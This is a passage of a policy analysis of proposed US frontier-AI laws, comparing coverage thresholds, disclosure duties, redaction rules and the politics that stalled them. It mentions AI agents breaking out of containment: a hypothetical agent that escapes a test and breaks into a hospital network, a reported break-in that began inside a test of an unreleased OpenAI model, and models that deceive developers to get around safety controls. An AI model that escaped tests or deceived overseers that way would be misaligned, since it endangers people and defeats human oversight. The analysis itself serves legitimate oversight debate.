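| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development | None | Regular re-evaluation; no official or direction named |
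| S. 5616, December 2024 | More than 10^26 operations; general-purpose, or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities; and accessible to US users | None | Congress, in either direction; Commerce recommends any changes at least every two years |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None | The energy secretary proposes a new definition, in either direction; Congress must enact a joint resolution approving it |
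| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General-purpose model; more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Basic duties: none. Registration: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months. Licensed verifier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The under secretary, upward only |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | The homeland security secretary, every year, in either direction |
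| Warner's S. 5061, July 2026 | Shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | None | No number to change; a board reassesses the tests |

Congress could amend any of these tests by passing another law. The joint resolution in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would be hardly any easier, since it goes through the same steps as a bill. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would order the homeland security secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment, so the figures in the table might change by then.

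### Four cases

Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in the United States. Over three years the company has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI.

A start-up with 12 employees downloads a published general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It adapts the model to draft contracts, using a little more computing power, and sells the result.

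A small biotechnology company trains a specialist model with 10^24 operations. The model designs harmless viruses for gene therapy, but it could also help a malicious user design a dangerous one.

Finally, suppose Larkspur never releases its model and uses it only for its own engineering.

| Text | Larkspur's model on sale | Start-up's adapted model | Biology model | Larkspur's model kept internal |
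|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Yes | Unclear | Perhaps, as a high-risk use | Yes |
| April 2024 framework | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes, but no license needed |
| S. 5616 | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, and no review |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Only if the changes are substantial | No | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with registration | Perhaps, without registration | No | Yes, with registration |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, though perhaps not at first | No | No | No |
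| Warner's S. 5061 | If it is good at dangerous tasks | If it is good at dangerous tasks | If it is good at dangerous tasks | No duty before release |

Larkspur's commercial model is the easiest case, but the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover it at first. The Act counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the individual model, a model released on September 1 would have earned nothing the year before, and the Act could not cover it until January. The department could avoid this delay by counting revenue from all of Larkspur's large models together.

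The start-up would have the most trouble under Romney's bill, which treats anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as its developer. The start-up would have to run the government's test before selling its contract-drafting tool, and follow standards for protecting the weights from theft even though anyone can download the original model. The bill also says that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", which is hard to reconcile with giving a 12-person company the duties of a frontier laboratory.

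Hawley and Blumenthal's bill applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, but it doesn't define how much modification is substantial. Its fines start at $1 million a day. The House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so a start-up's adapted version of a frontier model would also count as a frontier model. The start-up could still argue that it had not "trained" a frontier model, only adjusted someone else's. If it lost that argument, it would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but it would be far too small to have to register.

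Romney's two texts both list biology as a dangerous subject, but the lists apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The biology model used 1 percent of that, so neither text would have covered it. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it even with a bigger training run, because that bill covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

Warner's test could catch it, but only after training, and a small company might never think to run the test.

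The FRONTIER Act most clearly covers the internal model, since a large company could not "develop, deploy, or operate" one without registering. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Larkspur could argue that an internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", though courts usually read that phrase broadly. Coverage under Romney's bill would depend on whether Larkspur's own employees count as "users in the United States".

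The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in it. The bill covers only systems offered to others, so it would miss an internal model, and its definition of an incident excludes structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began inside such a test.

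### Why a fixed compute line ages

Over time, 10^26 operations cost less and developers can achieve more with them. The falling cost is a reason to raise the threshold, while the growing capability is a reason to lower it.

Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. After four years, the same run would cost about $35 million if the price of computing halves every two years, or about $55 million if it halves every three. Many more companies could then afford to reach the threshold, unless it rose.

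More efficient training has the reverse effect. If better methods halve the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability every year, a rival could match Larkspur's 5 × 10^26-operation model with fewer than 10^26 operations after about two years and four months. If the halving takes two years, the rival would need about four years and eight months. In either case, a compute test would cover the new model only if its threshold were lowered.

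These prices and halving times are assumptions, and the real rates are hard to establish. Chip prices can rise when demand exceeds supply. Researchers infer gains in efficiency by comparing models that also differ in size and training data, and their estimates depend on which abilities they measure. In this example, doubling the assumed halving time gives Congress more than two extra years before the threshold fails.

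Models also improve after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The FRONTIER Act accounts for part of this improvement by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10^25 on this later training.

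But the bill does not count the computing power a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer can let the model work longer on each problem, or connect it to better software, without adding to the total. If such changes made a model perform like one trained with five times as much computing power, a model trained with slightly more than 2 × 10^25 operations would perform like one above the threshold. The factor of five is an illustration, and the real gain varies by task, since extra time may help a model with a mathematical proof but not with a fact it never learned.

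Setting the threshold by cost solves one of these problems. At the prices above, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price of computing halves, it buys twice as many, so the threshold rises with ordinary models' use of computing and the law doesn't start to cover them. A cost threshold still misses dangerous models that cost less to train. The bill also doesn't specify whether the "prevailing" cloud price is the price during training or the current one. If it is the current price, the $139 million model would no longer be covered once prices halved, even though its abilities would be the same.

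The FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to consider advances in both hardware and algorithms when reviewing the thresholds. However, the under secretary can only raise the thresholds, which can correct for cheaper hardware but not for better algorithms.

### Registering models or companies

The FRONTIER Act would register only companies, whereas the 2023 framework would also have registered their models. Warner's bill would still require developers to register each frontier model, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

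A list of companies is much easier to maintain than a list of models. A large developer may release several models a year and modify each one repeatedly, so a register of models needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new entry. The company usually stays the same, and its accounts already show its revenue and spending. Registering the company also covers models that it has not finished or will never release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to include its affiliates' figures, so it could not avoid the thresholds by splitting into smaller firms.

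Financial thresholds also protect start-ups and universities. Roughly five companies would be in the top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article from the Canary Institute, which was preparing comments for the bill's sponsors.

The weakness of this approach is that a company's size is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. An Illinois General Assembly bill on frontier AI includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. A register of models could include the biology model if inclusion depended on abilities, whereas a register of large companies would leave it out however dangerous it became.

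Revenue is an especially poor test of coverage for a laboratory that raises money from investors and sells nothing. The June 2026 discussion draft added a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a rich laboratory without revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations. It gave the example of SSI, a company it said was worth $32 billion. The article says the FRONTIER Act fixes this by applying the basic duties to anyone who exceeds the compute threshold.

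The fix does not extend to registration, because a company has to register only if it exceeds both financial thresholds. A laboratory that spent $4 billion in three years and earned nothing would have to report incidents but not register. It might reach the $50 million revenue threshold if interest on its investors' money counted, but the bill does not define "gross revenues". Anthropic's June 2026 framework handles this better. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion.

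Congress could also combine the two approaches. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends extending the FRONTIER Act's register to every developer above the compute threshold, regardless of its finances. That would add the laboratory without revenue, and the filing is short enough for a small company to manage. It could also add the start-up that adapted someone else's model to draft contracts, so Congress would first have to decide whether adapting a model counts as training one.

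## What developers would have had to disclose

Depending on which proposal became law, a developer might have had to file anything from an office address to a complete copy of its model. The proposals also differed in who would see the information. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill, officials would receive whatever they requested, but almost none of it would be public. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish much of the information on their own websites and send the government confidential reports on incidents and internal use.

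### What each text would collect

Only the FRONTIER Act has detailed rules on ownership. Under the House text, a privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did at any time in the past five years. Officials could therefore see if a foreign investor had sold its stake just before the company registered. A publicly traded developer would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more, and most large listed companies have none. Securities law already makes most holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares identify themselves, so the difference matters less than it seems.

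Neither Romney's bill nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires a developer to report how many operations it used to train a model, although both use that number to decide which models they cover. A company that calculated its total at slightly below 10^26 would file nothing under the FRONTIER Act, and the under secretary would have no figure to check. Romney's bill also left out the reports on planned training that Biden's executive order had required.

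Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, according to AGORA's copy, would require developers to describe their training data to users and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate a model's performance. Their 2025 bill, according to the U.S. Congress text, would instead let the energy secretary demand the training data itself, and users and researchers would receive nothing.

Romney's bill is less direct. The official test that developers would run before release could be used to assess "the types of data on which the model is trained", according to the U.S. Congress text. That could be useful if, for example, the developer had trained the model on many virology papers. The FRONTIER Act does not list training data among the things a developer must report.

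The 2025 testing bill is also the only one of these texts that would expressly let the government demand a model's weights, code and architecture (the design of the mathematical function). Its list includes the "interface engine", probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a finished model. With these materials, the Energy Department could run a model on its own computers without relying on the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would keep the weights, although outside auditors could examine the developer's systems.

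Romney's bill would require developers to give test results to the Commerce Department, while the FRONTIER Act would require them to publish the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report by the time it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would include the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. It would also give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, much of which a company would advertise anyway. The summary from Lori Trahan's office says the report would cover a model's capabilities, but the bill's list has no separate item for them.

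The smallest frontier developers might have no test results to report, because the bill requires developers to publish assessments conducted under their safety frameworks, which only large developers have to write. A small company's report could list its model's languages and release date without disclosing whether anyone had tested the model's ability to help build a weapon.

Under both Romney's bill and the 2024 outline from Senator Jack Reed's office, developers would have sent security reports to the government. The FRONTIER Act would instead have large developers describe in their published frameworks how they protect model weights, leaving out details that could help an attacker.

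The 2023 framework included incident reporting, but the 2024 outline, Romney's bill and the 2025 testing bill do not require it. The FRONTIER Act would restore the requirement. Developers would report stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. They would give the date, explain why the incident qualified, and state whether it involved internal use.

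Members of the public could use the same confidential channel, so an employee could report an incident the company had not disclosed. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to read. Starting in 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary without company names.

The FRONTIER Act also contains the only requirement to report regularly on internal use. In the coalition letter that ARI published in September 2026, the groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what such models could do. The act would partly address this complaint because large developers would send the government a summary of the risks about every three months. But the public would not see these summaries, and the government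 would not automatically receive the full assessments behind them.

The table shows what each text names, when the developer would provide it and who would receive it. Romney's bill and the 2025 bill also let officials ask for further material, so they could still request some items marked "Not named" under those bills.

| Information | April 2024 framework | S. 5616 (Romney) | S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | FRONTIER Act |
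|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Not named | Data center owners only; to the Commerce office | Not named | At registration and every year; to the under secretary, who publishes a list |
| Training compute and location | Sellers and cloud companies report large purchases or use; to the oversight body | Owners report the largest data centers' locations; to the Commerce office | Details of training, on request; to the energy secretary | Not named |
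| Training data | Not named | Types of data, if the test covers them, before release; to the Commerce office | The data itself, on request; to the energy secretary | Not named |
| Architecture and weights | Not named | Features of the weights, if the test covers them, before release; to the Commerce office | Both, on request; to the energy secretary | Not filed; auditors may examine systems |
| Test results | Evaluation before release; with the oversight body | Before release; to the Commerce office | The department runs tests and reports to the developer | By release; to the public, with redactions |
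| Security measures | Possible reports, no date; to the oversight body | Reports, with dates left to regulation; to the Commerce office | Not named | In the safety framework; to the public, with redactions |
| Incidents | Not named | Not named | Not named | Within 72 hours; to the under secretary, in confidence |
| Internal use | Not named | Not named | Not named | Risk summary, usually every three months; to the under secretary, in confidence |

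### From a training plan to a break-in

Suppose Larkspur decides in January to start training a model on March 1. Its revenue and spending put it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and each law has been in force for several years. Employees begin using the model in July, and the company releases it on September 1. At noon on October 5, Larkspur discovers that an agent running on an internal copy has escaped from a test and broken into a hospital's network, where it could interrupt patients' treatment. Larkspur would file the following:

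- **April 2024 framework:** a notice that it is developing the model, another before training starts on March 1, possibly reports on safeguards and security, and a license application before release. It would file nothing about the employees' use or the break-in.
- **S. 5616:** reports on its safeguards and cybersecurity, at whatever times the regulations set, followed by a notice and its test results before release. If it owned one of the largest data centers, it would also report the location. It would not have to report the break-in.
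- **S. 2938:** whatever the energy secretary requested. This could include the weights and training data, possibly while training was still under way. The secretary could probably ask for records of the break-in too, because the program studies how likely such incidents are, but Larkspur would not have to volunteer them.
- **FRONTIER Act:** no notice of the training run, but a current registration, regular summaries of internal risks, and a published report on the model by September 1. Larkspur would report the break-in to law enforcement by noon on October 6, because it poses an imminent risk of death, and to the under secretary by noon on October 8.

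The FRONTIER Act would also require further reports if the break-in changed the opinion of Larkspur's licensed verifier. Suppose the verifier reports on October 10 that the company's safeguards are no longer adequate. Larkspur would have a week to describe its planned fixes, and the verifier would then have another week to judge them. By October 31, Larkspur would have to send the under secretary its response and the verifier's opinion.

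The government would learn about the model earliest under the 2024 framework and about the break-in earliest under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could get both early warnings by adding a short notice of training to the FRONTIER Act. Officials would then already know which model was involved when an incident report arrived, and the notice would take Larkspur very little work.

### Bills for public disclosure

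Other bills would require disclosure mainly for the benefit of consumers, researchers and artists. In December 2023 Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The bill expired with the 118th Congress, but Beyer introduced a new version, H.R. 8094, on March 26, 2026, with Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs.

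Under the 2026 bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, would decide what developers must disclose. According to the press release on Capitol Releases, some information would go only to the FTC and some to the public. LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) states that the bill would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users and give the FTC a year to write the rules. The bill would therefore not cover a dangerous model that had few users or was never released.

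FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that the sponsors wanted developers to describe their training data, how they manage it, and the model's purposes and possible unintended effects. Developers would also explain what precautions apply when a model answers questions on subjects such as elections, health care, hiring and weapons. Beyer argued that these disclosures would help people decide whether to trust a model for a particular use, since a biased one could lead to a rejected loan or a bad medical decision.

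The bill also lists the computing power used to train and run the model, which is missing from the FRONTIER Act's reports. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a company building on someone else's covered model would link to the original developer's disclosures and follow the FTC's rules for any significant changes of its own. A start-up that adapts a published model to draft contracts, for example, could explain its changes without having to reconstruct how another company trained the original.

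Enforcement would be fairly gentle. Alston & Bird note that the bill would create no new penalties, because a violation would count as a violation of the existing FTC Act. FedScoop reports that companies would get at least two weeks' notice before any enforcement action, and small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period. The bill would exempt "fully open-source" models. Outsiders cannot tell from published weights which data the developer used, so the exemption makes most sense if developers of such models must also publish their data.

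Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that TechNet, an industry group, supported federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, thought companies might welcome a federal standard but worry about letting the FTC write it, given criticism that the agency had become politicized. That concern is reasonable because the bill leaves much of the detail to the commission. Congress could reduce the risk by listing the required disclosures in the statute, but it would then have to amend the law whenever one became outdated.

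*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 24, 2026, that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a similar Senate bill that the FTC would enforce. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* identifies it as the AI Systems Transparency Act. Companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse and dangerous operation. They would have to update the disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an old one.

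The House and Senate bills appear to be separate. They overlap in purpose and both rely on the FTC, but they have no main sponsor in common, and the Senate bill covers open models while the House bill exempts those that are fully open. Neither bill's sponsors are known to have presented the Senate bill as a companion, or matching bill, to Beyer's House bill.

The Senate bill seems to have grown out of concern about chatbots. In December 2025 the same four senators wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, after reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In a letter released by Senator Britt's office, they compare the reports companies publish on their models to nutrition labels. The 2026 bill would make such disclosure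 compulsory.

The CLEAR Act, a copyright bill from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, comes closer to creating a register. According to TheWrap's *Adam Schiff’s Proposed Bill Would Require Tech Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works*, companies would have to file a notice of the copyrighted works used to train a model before releasing it, and do the same for models already available to the public. The Copyright Office would put the notices in a public database, and companies that did not comply would face civil penalties. As TheWrap describes the bill, the filing would amount to registration, but the database would help copyright holders find out whether a company had used their works, not whether its model was dangerous.

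### Redactions and freedom-of-information requests

A detailed safety report can reveal trade secrets or show an attacker how to get around a model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their methods of preventing risks. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for at least five years, and send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

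The bill is inconsistent about the yearly audit. The general rule on redactions would give the under secretary the full report, but a more specific rule would require the developer to send only the redacted version. A developer could argue that the specific rule takes precedence. Congress should settle this, since an official can hardly judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text.

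If the attorney general thought a redaction in a licensed verifier's report on one of the largest developers went too far, the under secretary would have to review it within 30 days. The bill provides no similar review for the yearly audits or the reports on new models, so a company could remove an embarrassing test result by claiming it was a trade secret, leaving others to challenge the redaction in court.

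A developer's unpublished document may become public once an agency has it, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. Agencies may withhold some kinds of records, including trade secrets and confidential business information. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the verifiers' reports and supporting materials from FOIA entirely. The exemption covers only material disclosed under the bill's section on verifiers, so it does not extend to incident reports or the summaries of internal risks.

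The under secretary would have to restrict those reports to staff with a specific need to see them. That rule does not clearly override FOIA, so if a journalist asked for Larkspur's report on the hospital break-in, the department would probably have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions and defend each deletion. It could make a good case for withholding the software flaw the agent had used, but a weaker one for withholding the date.

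State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports. This would help a state respond to an attack on one of its hospitals, but the federal exemption would not protect the states' copies from requests under state public-records laws. Congress could require states to keep the reports confidential as a condition of receiving them.

Romney's bill would have required the new Commerce office to write procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information. The 2025 testing bill has no comparable requirement, even though it could give the government far more valuable material. Its tests would be classified, but that would not automatically classify the code and data that developers handed over. Developers would still have some protection, because existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authorization.

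### Whether the files would attract thieves

One objection to collecting this information is that a government office would hold in one place what a spy would otherwise have to steal from several companies. Even good confidentiality rules do not stop a hacker. Anyone who copied the weights from the Energy Department would have the models themselves. Test results could also be dangerous, since others could use a report on how testers got a model to help design a pathogen to do the same until the developer fixed the problem.

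Government systems do get hacked, including one run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would have set the cybersecurity standards for AI developers under Romney's bill. In January 2024, an intruder got into an online system where the agency held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but warned the plants that someone might have seen it.

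The best reply is that a register need not contain such sensitive information. Most of what the FRONTIER Act's register would contain would be public or easy to find, so a thief would gain little from it. The objection therefore applies to collecting weights, test results and security reports, but hardly at all to keeping a list of developers.

The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer require its yearly auditor to read sensitive documents on the premises, without copying them or taking notes. However, licensed verifiers would send the under secretary detailed reports on weaknesses at the largest developers. The bill requires regulations on how to submit those reports securely, but someone who broke into the department's files could still learn which company was easiest to attack.

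The objection is strongest against the 2025 testing bill. The company would keep its own copy of the model after giving one to the Energy Department, so a thief could choose whichever was easier to steal. The bill's supporters could answer that the department already protects nuclear secrets and might guard a model better than a young company does, but that would not protect the company's copy. The extra risk may be worth taking if the department cannot test a model properly at the developer's site. Even then, the department should delete its copy of the weights once testing ends, which the bill does not require.

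## Why none of the proposals became law

Neither the House nor the Senate is known to have voted on any of these proposals, so there is no count of the members who opposed a register or a license. The evidence for why the proposals failed is what committee chairs, party leaders and two presidents did and said. Most bills fail in every Congress, including popular ones about technology. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* notes that the Kids Online Safety Act won a Senate vote of 91 to 3 in the previous Congress and had 75 cosponsors in the current one. The committee was still working on the bill in August 2026.

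### Missing texts, late texts and one committee

Procedure explains the early failures well. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the April 2024 outline had no legal text, so Congress had nothing to vote on. Romney's bill had legal text but only 15 days to pass. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill had legal text and enough time, but it went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, which is not known to have acted on it.

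Mark Warner tried to bypass the committee on September 29, 2026, by asking for unanimous consent to pass the bill he wrote with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill was so new it had no number. Its AI Safety Board, in the Commerce Department, would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in case of an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. Cruz objected, which was enough to defeat the request.

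Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating in haste. He told the Senate that he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. That morning, however, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled. Cruz told them that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress, and said the delay frustrated him.

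The objection is weak evidence about how much support Warner had, because a new bill on a disputed subject was never likely to pass without an objection. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that the Senate had passed two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, but those were much less contentious.

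Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had failed in the same way two weeks earlier when he asked for unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have an off switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that the requirement could extend to search engines and software that doctors use, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

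Congress passed a long, contested bill in less than three months in 2026, with an election in the middle, which weakens the procedural explanation. Senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a nearly 500-page overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure, in September. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to move it forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it 62 to 33 ten days later and the House agreed by 249 to 176 on December 1. Two Democratic senators from Oregon had refused to agree to a schedule for debate, but the sponsors had enough votes to proceed without them.

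Cruz was also willing to move some AI bills. In August his committee approved several measures on children and chatbots by voice vote, including one he had sponsored with Schatz. The rules made it easy for opponents to stop frontier-model bills, but they don't explain why so few people with power over the schedule tried to get around those opponents.

### What the party leaders wanted

In the 118th Congress, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer handled AI through the bipartisan working group to which Romney and his colleagues sent their outline. A month later, in May 2024, the group published its report, usually called the roadmap. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Business Standard, reports that the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around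 it, and that little followed. The roadmap was advice, so other members still had to turn it into bills and get them through committees. By the time Romney introduced his bill in December, Schumer was about to lose his majority.

House Speaker Mike Johnson at first seemed more eager for a law. In March 2026 he told a technology conference that "inaction is unacceptable", but he gave no timetable (Mueller, 2026, *White House doubles down on AI bill*). On September 29, speaking outside the White House after a lunch with Trump and the heads of the largest technology companies, he promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but he would not commit to a bill. The Associated Press described him as largely deferring to the White House, so his change of tone may reflect Trump's position more than his own.

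The main problem with attributing the proposals' failure to leadership is that Thune's interest did not produce even the text of a bill. As majority leader, he had more control over the Senate's schedule than anyone else, and he was personally negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk.

Some Democrats also saw advantages in waiting. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many of them would rather legislate after the midterm elections, when they might have more control over the result. When a reporter asked Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she answered, "It's June." Waiting was reasonable for a party that expected to win, but it meant at least several more months without federal rules. Warner, Schatz and Kim evidently disagreed, since they asked for a vote five weeks before the election. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes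 over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties.

### The race with China

Many opponents of federal rules believed that the rules would help China by slowing American companies but not Chinese ones, which would shrink the United States' valuable lead in AI. In remarks reported in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, Trump said of AI, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." He described a race with a winner and a loser and no "second place". Altman was answering a question about the same race when he discussed prior approval in 2025.

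The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on what a bill requires. A licensing process with no deadline could keep an American model off the market for months while a Chinese competitor released its own, and early access for testing could also delay a company somewhat. But a company can register and continue working the same day. Even the much more detailed quarterly reports proposed under Biden would have taken little staff time, so registration could hardly determine which country leads in AI.

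Opponents can reply that a register would make it easier to require licenses later, because the government would already know who the developers are. This is a fair concern about the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which put registration and licensing in the same paragraph, and about the registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues, which they described as a foundation for licensing. But Congress would still have to pass another law to require licenses, and opponents would have the same opportunities to block it.

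Some Republicans thought the country could regulate AI and still lead in it. Ripon Advance quotes Jay Obernolte saying that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI." By mid-September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were in the AI race, had also called for more government oversight, although Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA played down the danger.

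The administration's chip policy fits this explanation worst. Advanced chips would help Chinese developers far more than an American company's paperwork would. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped. Supporters of these sales often argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be right, but it means accepting some help to a competitor for the sake of another goal, and supporters of a register ask for a much smaller sacrifice.

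This inconsistency is the administration's and doesn't show that Cruz or other members of Congress were insincere. Members of both parties were trying to restrict chip sales to China in late 2026, so fear of China could lead Congress to regulate the industry as well as to leave it alone.

### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

Trump was the most powerful opponent of new requirements. On September 14, 2026, he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". He also offered alternatives to a statute, which made it easier for Republicans in Congress to wait.

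The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, issued in June, would give officials some of the same information as mandatory reviews, but a company could decline or withdraw. The order also seems to have hurt talks in the Senate. Senator Cantwell said that before the order "we were willing to talk", though she didn't explain what had changed.

The review was supposed to reassure people, but it was highly secretive. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that the White House gave high-level details to a handful of companies but did not publish them. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked it to publish them. In August, Warner and four other Democrats complained that the standards for judging whether a model threatened national security were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic,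 Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office.

Besides relying on volunteers, the administration in June used export controls against two Anthropic models, as described earlier, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to Lau and colleagues. These actions weaken the argument that the president opposed any government interference with a release, since he accepted some when his own officials could decide case by case. A statute would have required them to follow published rules and perhaps defend their decisions in court.

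Trump and the technology executives signed their accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. According to Roll Call, the accord made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed steps for doing so, and said that "over time" it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Until then, a company that ignored them would not be violating a statute. Trump told reporters that there was wide agreement on "self-regulation", and that the Department of Justice and the FBI already provided regulation.

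Soon after the accord, Speaker Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and its promise of internal and external reviews instead of describing the legislation he wanted. This is the best evidence that voluntary measures took the place of a law, at least for him. Schatz replied on the Senate floor that the companies were approaching what he called the biggest stock offerings in human history, and he doubted they would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share prices. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, thought self-imposed rules and some kind of certification could be a start.

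Still, the president's opposition does not fully explain why the proposals failed. Biden asked Congress to develop AI policies after his 2023 order, but it passed none of the registration or licensing proposals while he was in office. Trump's White House did not always oppose a statute, either. In March 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the administration was "very optimistic" about getting a bipartisan bill that year. That month the White House also published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration was therefore willing to accept a federal law that was light and replaced stricter state rules.

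### State law as the price of federal rules

A federal law that preempts state law displaces what states have enacted or might enact. Preemption was the main attraction of a federal AI law for companies and the main reason many Democrats and some Republicans opposed one.

| Date | Proposal or action | Effect on state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget reconciliation bill | None allowed for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
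| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | The Justice Department would challenge them in court; states with "onerous" ones would lose some broadband money | Colorado rewrote its law before a court ruled on the department's suit |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A light national standard in their place | No statute |
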